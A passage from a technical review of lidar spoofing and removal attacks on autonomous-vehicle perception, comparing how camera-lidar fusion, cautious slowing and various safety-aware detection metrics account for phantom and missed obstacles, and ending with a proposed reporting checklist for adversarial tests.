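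Most modern fusion detectors use a neural network that combines the camera and lidar data and learns how much weight to give each, rather than having the sensors vote. According to the survey of 121 attack papers by Zhang and colleagues, a lidar error gets through fusion only if it outweighs the other sensors' evidence. With learned fusion, it is hard to predict when that will happen.

The test evidence is mixed. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* reports that several fusion detectors accepted fewer than 5% of simple phantoms without any special defence. LoGoNet, the only detector in ATLAS that uses cameras, did much worse, reporting 11% to 37% of phantoms depending on the setting. Its average of about 22% was within the range for the four lidar-only detectors that also use one scan at a time (19% to 25%). The ATLAS phantoms were copies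 of real cars' points, so they may have been more convincing than those in the earlier study.

LoGoNet did slightly better against removal attacks, missing the attacked car in 84% of scans on average, compared with 85% to 89% for the same four detectors. But when an attack deleted every lidar point in a 20-degree slice, LoGoNet missed the car in essentially every scan. The attack left the camera data unchanged, so a simple rule that accepted a detection from either sensor could still have used the camera.

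According to Zhang and colleagues, LoGoNet mainly uses images to enrich what the lidar has detected and does not explicitly check whether the two sensors agree. That would explain both results, because LoGoNet cannot use the images to reject a phantom with a strong lidar shape and has little to enrich when a car has no lidar points. ATLAS does not include a version of LoGoNet without cameras, which would show how much the images help.

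Voting and learned fusion could both fail if an attacker deceived two sensors in matching ways. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) report an 85.5% success rate for simulated attacks of this kind. It is unclear whether they tested fusion, because the detector they name, PointPillars, normally uses only lidar, and they give no lidar-only comparison.

### Slowing down when the data look jammed

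A vehicle can also respond to suspicious data by driving more cautiously. Sato and colleagues think software could fairly easily detect the random scatter of points that their removal attacks leave. They urge companies to check whether sensors are working properly and to plan what the vehicle should do if one is not. They mainly suggest slowing down, since human drivers get the same advice when they are unsure about the road ahead. They did not test this, and they say that how to respond depends on the situation and remains an open problem.

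The stopping distances suggest that driving more slowly could help a great deal. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 60 km/h that first detects a pedestrian 10 m ahead hits them at 52 km/h. At 35 km/h, with the same brakes and the same delay, it stops just in time. Driving at the lower speed adds 43 s to each kilometre, a small but certain loss of time that may prevent a death.

The warning has to come early enough, however. Slowing from 60 to 35 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 46 m. Braking harder would shorten that distance but would expose following traffic to some of the same risks as braking for a phantom obstacle. The warning also has to be reliable, because a vehicle that slowed down for every suspicious scan would be a nuisance, and a car doing 35 km/h on a motorway is a hazard.

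An attacker could trigger the slowdown on purpose. Interference too crude to hide a pedestrian or create a convincing phantom might still look like jamming, so this defence could make a vehicle easier to disrupt. If the vehicle stopped completely, the attacker could block a lane, much as the false wall did in the Autoware test. Slowing gradually limits the disruption and gives drivers behind time to react.

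Slowing down would help less against phantoms. A well-formed phantom does not leave the random scatter that jamming does, so a check for jamming could miss it, and the vehicle would brake for the phantom while travelling at its normal speed.

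## Which metrics capture both errors and their consequences?

No published metric fully captures both errors and the harm they do. The closest is a pair of scores from 2026 that convert each phantom or miss into the braking it would demand. Most alternatives either ignore phantoms or count them equally wherever they appear. A defence that removes phantoms but also removes a few real cars can therefore look better than no defence under one metric and worse under another.

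### What mAP and the nuScenes score leave out

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that mean average precision does not weight errors by location, so a phantom directly ahead of the vehicle lowers it about as much as one 30 m behind.

The nuScenes dataset ranks detectors by a broader measure, the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of the score is mAP, and the other half averages accuracy in position, size, heading, speed, and attributes such as whether a car is parked. The second half covers only objects that the detector has found, so misses and phantoms affect NDS only through mAP. Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene and found that NDS stayed about the same whether those vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

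In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a car is about to hit the vehicle at a junction and the vehicle's detector misses it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the detector still finds most other objects. Their own safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the two cars converge.

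### Attack success needs a clean baseline

Attack success rate is at least measured on a chosen target, but it also counts misses that would have happened without the attack. Such misses were common when Sato and colleagues road-tested the sensor that uses pulse fingerprinting.

A simple correction counts only the detections that the attack took away:

Share of detections removed = (miss rate under attack − clean miss rate) / (1 − clean miss rate)

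Applied to the runs at 60 km/h, it gives:

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Share of detections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% | 75% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% | None |
| 10–20 m | 50% | 72% | 44% |
| 0–10 m | 68% | 27% | None |

The last row is odd because the detector missed the pedestrian much less often under attack than without one, and removing points should not improve detection. The clean and attacked runs probably differed in some other way, or there were too few scans to give stable rates. Sato and colleagues also report only one clean rate per distance, so it has to serve as the baseline for all six speeds. The corrected figures are therefore rough, but still more informative than the raw ones.

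On the sensor with randomised timing, the detector found the pedestrian in every clean scan from 10 to 40 m, so its 96% miss rate under attack at 20 to 30 m is almost entirely due to the attack. The corrected success rates show no measurable effect on the second sensor at that distance, although the raw rates of 96% and 50% suggest that the attack worked about half as well there.

Measurements of phantoms also need a baseline, which is how often the detector reports an obstacle at the same place when nobody is interfering with the sensor. This rate may be close to zero on an empty test road but substantial beside a car-shaped bush.

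Chandorkar and colleagues report how far each attack lowers a detector's average precision and confidence relative to clean data, which makes detectors of different quality easier to compare. But average precision can fall because of misses, phantoms or both, so the two errors still need to be counted separately.

### Converting errors into braking

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure phantoms by False Speed Reduction (FSR) and misses by Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR). Both start from the constant braking that would just avoid hitting an object. If the object moves at a steady speed, this is:

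a = (v − u)² / (2 × (R − (v − u) × t))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, u is the object's speed, R is the distance between them and t is the delay before braking starts, which the team sets at 0.3 s. The term (v − u) × t is how much the gap shrinks during that delay. The two scores are then:

FSR = duration of the phantom × average a

MDR = highest a at any moment during the miss

FSR is in metres per second and MDR in metres per second squared. Because a missed object may be speeding up or slowing down, the team adds its acceleration to the MDR equations and solves them numerically. They cap a at 10 m/s², roughly the limit of emergency braking on a good road.

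FSR grows with time because a phantom can hold a vehicle back for as long as it lasts. MDR keeps only the worst moment, since one moment of impossible braking is enough for a crash. The team sorts both into four bands:

| Severity | FSR (phantoms) | MDR (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Below 1 m/s | Below 2 m/s² |
| Moderate | 1–2.5 m/s | 2–4 m/s² |
| Critical | 2.5–5 m/s | 4–6 m/s² |
| Imminent | Above 5 m/s | Above 6 m/s² |

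A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 4.5 m during the 0.3 s delay. The braking demand for a stationary phantom 40 m ahead is therefore 15² / (2 × 35.5), or 3.2 m/s². If that demand lasts 2 s, FSR is 6.3 m/s, which is in the top band. Now suppose a real stationary car is ahead, and the detector still misses it at 25 m but finds it immediately afterwards. The demand at that point is 15² / (2 × 20.5), so MDR is 5.5 m/s², one band lower.

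In the earlier example, a car travelling at 60 km/h first detected a pedestrian 20 m ahead. By the same formula, it needed to brake at 9.3 m/s² to stop in time, but it could brake at only 7 m/s², so it hit the pedestrian. When the detection distance falls to about 19 m, the required deceleration reaches the cap. MDR is therefore the same for a pedestrian whom the car detects at 15 m and hits at 42 km/h as for one whom it never detects and hits at 60 km/h.

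MDR can also be too low, because R is measured to the object's centre and not its nearest surface. If R is also measured from the vehicle's own centre, and both cars are 4.5 m long, a distance of 25 m leaves a gap of only 20.5 m. The true demand in the example would then be about 7 m/s², which is in the top band.

### Is FSR really lost speed?

FSR is better understood as accumulated braking demand than as an actual change in speed, although it has units of speed. It is calculated from recordings in which the vehicle never reacted to the phantom, so the demand keeps accumulating. The total can therefore exceed any speed a car could lose. The highest value on nuScenes was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h.

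This also affects the worked example. In a recording, the car would keep driving at 15 m/s towards a phantom fixed to the road. At half-second intervals, the phantom would be 40, 32.5, 25 and 17.5 m away, and the demand would rise from 3.2 to 8.7 m/s². The FSR for those 2 s would be 10.7 m/s instead of 6.3.

The averaging rule can inflate the score further because the average leaves out moments when the phantom was not on a possible collision course, while the duration includes them. A phantom that lasts 10 s and requires 3 m/s² for one of those seconds would get an FSR of 30 m/s instead of 3 m/s.

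The formula gives some phantoms too low a score. If a phantom keeps a fixed distance from the moving vehicle, as in half of the ATLAS injection settings, the two have the same speed and the formula gives a demand of zero. A planner might still slow down to open a safer gap, particularly if the phantom is only a few metres ahead.

FSR is also a poor guide to the risk of a rear-end crash. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom that lasted 12 s and required braking at about 1.5 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s. Another lasted 1.5 s, required braking at 6.4 m/s² and scored only 9.5 m/s. The second would be far more dangerous for a motorcyclist close behind. Reporting the peak braking required by each phantom alongside FSR would fix this, and the FSR calculation already produces that value.

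A third score, Lateral Evasion Acceleration, is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object. In the same scene, the braking score for a missed car in the vehicle's lane reached the 10 m/s² cap, but steering around the car required only about 0.5 m/s². A gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free.

### What FSR and MDR show on recorded drives

Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three perception systems. One combined a lidar detector with AB3DMOT, the tracker whose confirmation settings appeared earlier. CenterPoint also used lidar alone, while BEVFusion added cameras. These are the results for cars on nuScenes, where a track is one continuous error however many scans it lasts:

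| System | Phantom tracks | Cumulative FSR (m/s) | Missed tracks | Cumulative MDR (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but they required a third less braking in total, so counting phantoms alone would have ranked the two systems in the opposite order. BEVFusion's phantoms required 92% less braking than AB3DMOT's, but its misses required 29% more.

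That looks like a trade of one error for the other, but part of it may come from the choice of score threshold. The team ran every system at a threshold of 0.1, and a score of 0.1 does not mean the same thing for each detector. BEVFusion found 60% of the cars at this setting and AB3DMOT found 70%. At a lower threshold, BEVFusion might find more cars and still produce fewer phantoms than AB3DMOT. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that comparing the systems at equal recall would remove it but would require rebuilding every track at each threshold.

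The trade-off also did not recur on a second dataset, Argoverse 2, where BEVFusion had both fewer phantoms than AB3DMOT (1,780 against 5,315) and fewer misses (19,261 against 21,214). CenterPoint, however, had the fewest misses.

A more serious limit is that the scores do not account for lanes. Before scoring an error, the software checks whether the vehicle and the object could meet within five seconds if each accelerated, braked or swerved within ordinary limits. About 98% of the misses and 93% of the phantoms pass this check, including cars on the other side of the road. About 90% of the car misses with an MDR of 4 m/s² or more were over 1.75 m to the side of the vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 m.

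If that share were the same for every system, BEVFusion's 919 misses at this level would include about 92 near its path, and AB3DMOT's 696 would include about 70. The team argues that comparisons between systems are still informative because all systems go through the same check. That is true only if irrelevant cars make up a similar share of each system's misses. The 29% difference in cumulative MDR could come largely from cars that the vehicle was never going to hit.

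A stricter check, which follows each vehicle's box along a single predicted path, kept only 2% of the misses and 1% of the phantoms. It removes most irrelevant cars but can overlook a collision that would follow from a later turn. Neither check uses a map, so a better one would need to account for each vehicle's lane.

The scores still identify errors that simpler measures do not. Time to collision, the usual measure of urgency, is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. Of the 3,237 misses with an MDR above 3 m/s², 42% never had a time to collision below 2 s, so a search for failures using that limit would have excluded them. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding cases to examine more closely, not for certifying that a system is safe.

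The two totals also have different units, so combining them would require a judgement, like the one in the braking rule, about how many phantoms are as harmful as one miss.

### Measuring the change in the plan

Philion and colleagues use one formula for both kinds of error, based on how much an error changes the vehicle's plan. They trained a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will go over roughly the next four seconds. The network makes one prediction from the objects that human annotators marked and another from the detector's output. Planning KL-Divergence (PKL) measures the difference between the two predictions and is zero if they are identical.

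Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two sets of probabilities. For each possible outcome, it multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the second, then adds up the results. Suppose the network, given the true objects, predicts a 90% chance that the car keeps driving and a 10% chance that it stops. A phantom directly ahead changes these to 20% and 80%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8), or about 1.15. A phantom behind the car might change the prediction only to 88% and 12%, for a divergence of 0.002. The real network predicts positions on a fine grid, but the calculation is the same.

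PKL therefore counts phantoms fully and accounts for their position. When the team ranked a leading detector's worst moments on nuScenes by PKL, most involved phantoms close to the vehicle. In the worst one, a phantom made the truck ahead appear to be reversing.

However, PKL does not account for harm. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road, so the correct prediction is a 10% chance of driving on and a 90% chance of stopping. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the prediction changes to an 80% chance of driving on and a 20% chance of stopping. The divergence is 1.15, the same as for the phantom, although the phantom causes a needless stop and missing the pedestrian could kill someone.

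The main evidence for PKL is a survey of online workers, who judged which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. They agreed with PKL rather than NDS in 79% of 730 responses. The survey used only scenes where the two scores disagreed, and some workers' comments suggested that they had not understood the task. The survey shows that PKL fits ordinary intuition better than NDS does, but not that it predicts crashes.

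Later evidence on PKL is mixed. *USC*, a 2022 paper on a rival metric, cites a validation study in which NDS tracked actual collision rates better than PKL did. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and mAP broadly agree across a whole dataset but differ at intersections, in dense traffic, at high speed, in rain and at night. For one detector, average PKL was 0.13 when the vehicle was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, while mAP hardly changed (0.49 and 0.51). This makes sense because few errors change the plan of a stationary car. The paper also notes that the planning network is not given the vehicle's route, so at an intersection it may have no way to determine whether the car should turn left or right.

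*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based score, reports serious errors that PKL failed to identify. In one example, faulty perception made a vehicle brake extremely sharply when it should have braked gently. Any such score depends on its planner, so an error that matters to one vehicle may be harmless to another.

### Accepting safe errors and rejecting dangerous ones

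A vehicle stops early if its detector places a real car slightly too close, but may stop too late if the detector places the car too far away. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, built this difference into planning-aware average precision. The metric leaves out objects hidden behind others and matches boxes by the average distance between their corners. It also rejects a match if the reported box's nearest surface is more than 0.5 m farther away than the real box's nearest surface.

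They tested the idea in closed loop on nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software. The planner received the true objects with small deliberate errors, and the benchmark scored its driving:

| Error in reported position | mAP | Planning-aware mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m, 0.6 m too close | 83 | 77 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m, 0.6 m too far | 83 | 25 | 0.858 |
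| Objects beyond 20 m, 0.6 m too close | 77 | 79 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, 0.6 m too far | 77 | 25 | 0.925 |

Unlike ordinary mAP, planning-aware mAP clearly distinguished the dangerous error from the safe one. Tanaka and colleagues also write that their score reflects the smaller effect of errors at long range, but the table does not support this. The score fell to 25 in both "too far" cases, although the distant error barely affected the driving.

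The score counts phantoms only through precision, so a phantom in the vehicle's path lowers the score no more than one beside the road. A real car reported slightly too far away can also count as a phantom, because its reported box no longer matches the car's actual position. The nuPlan tests included no true phantoms.

*USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) has a similar aim. Its "uncompromising spatial constraints" require a reported box to completely cover the real object as seen from the vehicle. The score multiplies two numbers, each between 0 and 1. The first is the share of the object's outline that the box covers in a forward view. The second compares the box's distance with the object's at the nearest point and visible corners, and falls below 1 if the box is farther away. Suppose a box covers the whole outline of a car whose near side is 10 m away. The score is about 0.91 if the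 box places that side at 11 m, and 1 if it places it at 9 m.

USC applies only to objects the detector has found, so neither phantoms nor complete misses affect it. It also never penalises a box for being too large or too close, even if the box sticks out into the lane and makes the vehicle brake. The team therefore averages USC with NDS into a combined score, NDS-USC. Since mAP makes up half of NDS, it is only a quarter of the combined score. A fall of 0.3 points in mAP, like the one that parked phantoms caused for MSF-8f in ATLAS, would directly lower NDS-USC by less than 0.1 points.

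In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors with an emergency-braking function in closed-loop simulation and compared each score with the vehicle's collision rate. The strength of the correlation was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS, 0.814 for USC alone and 0.925 for NDS-USC, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation for the combined score, NDS-USC, is strong, but it is based on several detectors and could change considerably with a few more.

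Collision rate also tests mainly for missed obstacles. A vehicle that braked for everything would rarely hit anything ahead of it, so a high correlation with collisions is weak evidence that a score captures the consequences of phantom obstacles.

The 2026 paper gives further evidence that it matters where a box falls short. Its team retrained SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path, to focus more on the side of each object that faces the vehicle. The collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. NDS also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by NDS would have picked the version with more collisions.

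These scores can change which detector looks best. In Tanaka and colleagues' comparison, BEVFusion had the highest mAP (68.4, against 56.3 for CenterPoint), but CenterPoint scored higher on the planning-aware version (36.9 against 26.0). BEVFusion also looked weaker on USC than on the usual scores.

### Scoring the harm of a miss

EPSM, the score that fell to 0.04 at the junction, puts the most weight on injury. It combines an object score with a lane-detection score. For each missed object, Gamerdinger and colleagues estimate how critical the object is, mainly from the time to a collision or near miss, and how severe a collision would be. They multiply these two estimates, then give the worst object 16 times the usual weight and the second worst four times. The object score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest.

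Severity estimates come from statistical models of real crashes. For a pedestrian, the chance of death or serious injury is estimated from the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age. For a 40-year-old, the estimate is about 80% at 50 km/h and 34% at 30 km/h.

EPSM then treats any chance below 50% as causing no harm to the pedestrian, which is questionable. If that 40-year-old were the only critical object and the vehicle missed them at 30 km/h, the object score would be about 0.73. On the paper's scale, that score means "good, low risk of bodywork damage", even though the paper's injury model gives a one in three chance of death or serious injury.

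The object score has no term for phantom obstacles, so a detector that found every real object would score a perfect 1 even if it also reported false ones all over the road.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier metric from the same research group, first presented in 2020, that counts phantoms as well as misses. The score is based partly on an accuracy measure that subtracts misses and phantoms equally, and is then lowered for each missed object that could cause a crash. A miss that would probably be fatal reduces the score to zero. Phantoms count equally wherever they appear, and the newer object score leaves them out.

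| Metric | Counts phantoms? | Depends on where the phantom is? | Check against driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSR and MDR | Yes, through FSR | Yes, but ignores lanes | None |
| PKL | Yes | Yes | Survey of human judgements; mixed later evidence |
| Planning-aware AP | Only through precision | No | Closed loop, without phantoms |
| USC | No | No | Simulated collisions |
| NDS-USC | Only through mAP | No | Simulated collisions |
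| EPSM object score | No | No | Scored recorded accidents, with no vehicle reacting |

FSR and MDR together, or PKL, would therefore be the better starting point for an adversarial test. A removal attack might affect any of these metrics except USC alone, but an attack that stopped a vehicle with a phantom obstacle could leave the USC and EPSM object scores unchanged.

### What an adversarial test should report

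Since each metric leaves something important out, a test of lidar interference should report the underlying measurements as well as any summary score. Six items would cover most of the problems in the published results:

| Item | For hidden obstacles | For phantoms |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of real obstacles missed | Phantoms near the planned path, per scan or per hour |
| Clean baseline | Miss rate for the same obstacles without an attack | Phantom rate at the same place without an attack |
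| Matched threshold | Same clean miss rate for every detector | Same threshold as in the removal test |
| Distance | Miss rate in each distance band | Distance at which the phantom first appears |
| Duration | Longest unbroken miss | Longest unbroken phantom |
| Closed-loop outcome | Collisions and impact speeds | Peak braking, time stopped and gap to the car behind |

The detection threshold has to be the same for both attacks. Otherwise, an evaluator could make a detector look weak against both by testing phantoms at a low threshold and removal at a high one. Developers could make a defence look strong against both by doing the reverse. Neither result would apply to a real vehicle, which has to use one threshold whichever attack it faces.

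The list includes duration because a tracker can bridge scattered misses but not a long run of them, and the error rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Several studies report some of these items. Sato and colleagues give miss rates by distance, with clean baselines, and closed-loop outcomes for both errors, but no detection rate for phantoms at speed. In ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues measured both error rates on the same detectors, but they did not match thresholds, measure clean miss rates for the targeted cars, or run a closed-loop test. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* reports closed-loop outcomes for both errors in highway simulations, but the simulations included no detector whose threshold could be matched.

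No published study appears to combine all six items. In particular, none seems to have set several detectors to the same miss rate on clean data, tested each against both attacks, and then measured how the vehicle drove. Evaluators could run a first version without a test track by feeding the detectors' output on existing benchmark data into a simulated vehicle, much as Wang, Luo and colleagues did with missed stop signs. That would show whether a detector that reports fewer phantoms also causes fewer needless stops, and whether it causes more collisions with obstacles that an attack has hidden.
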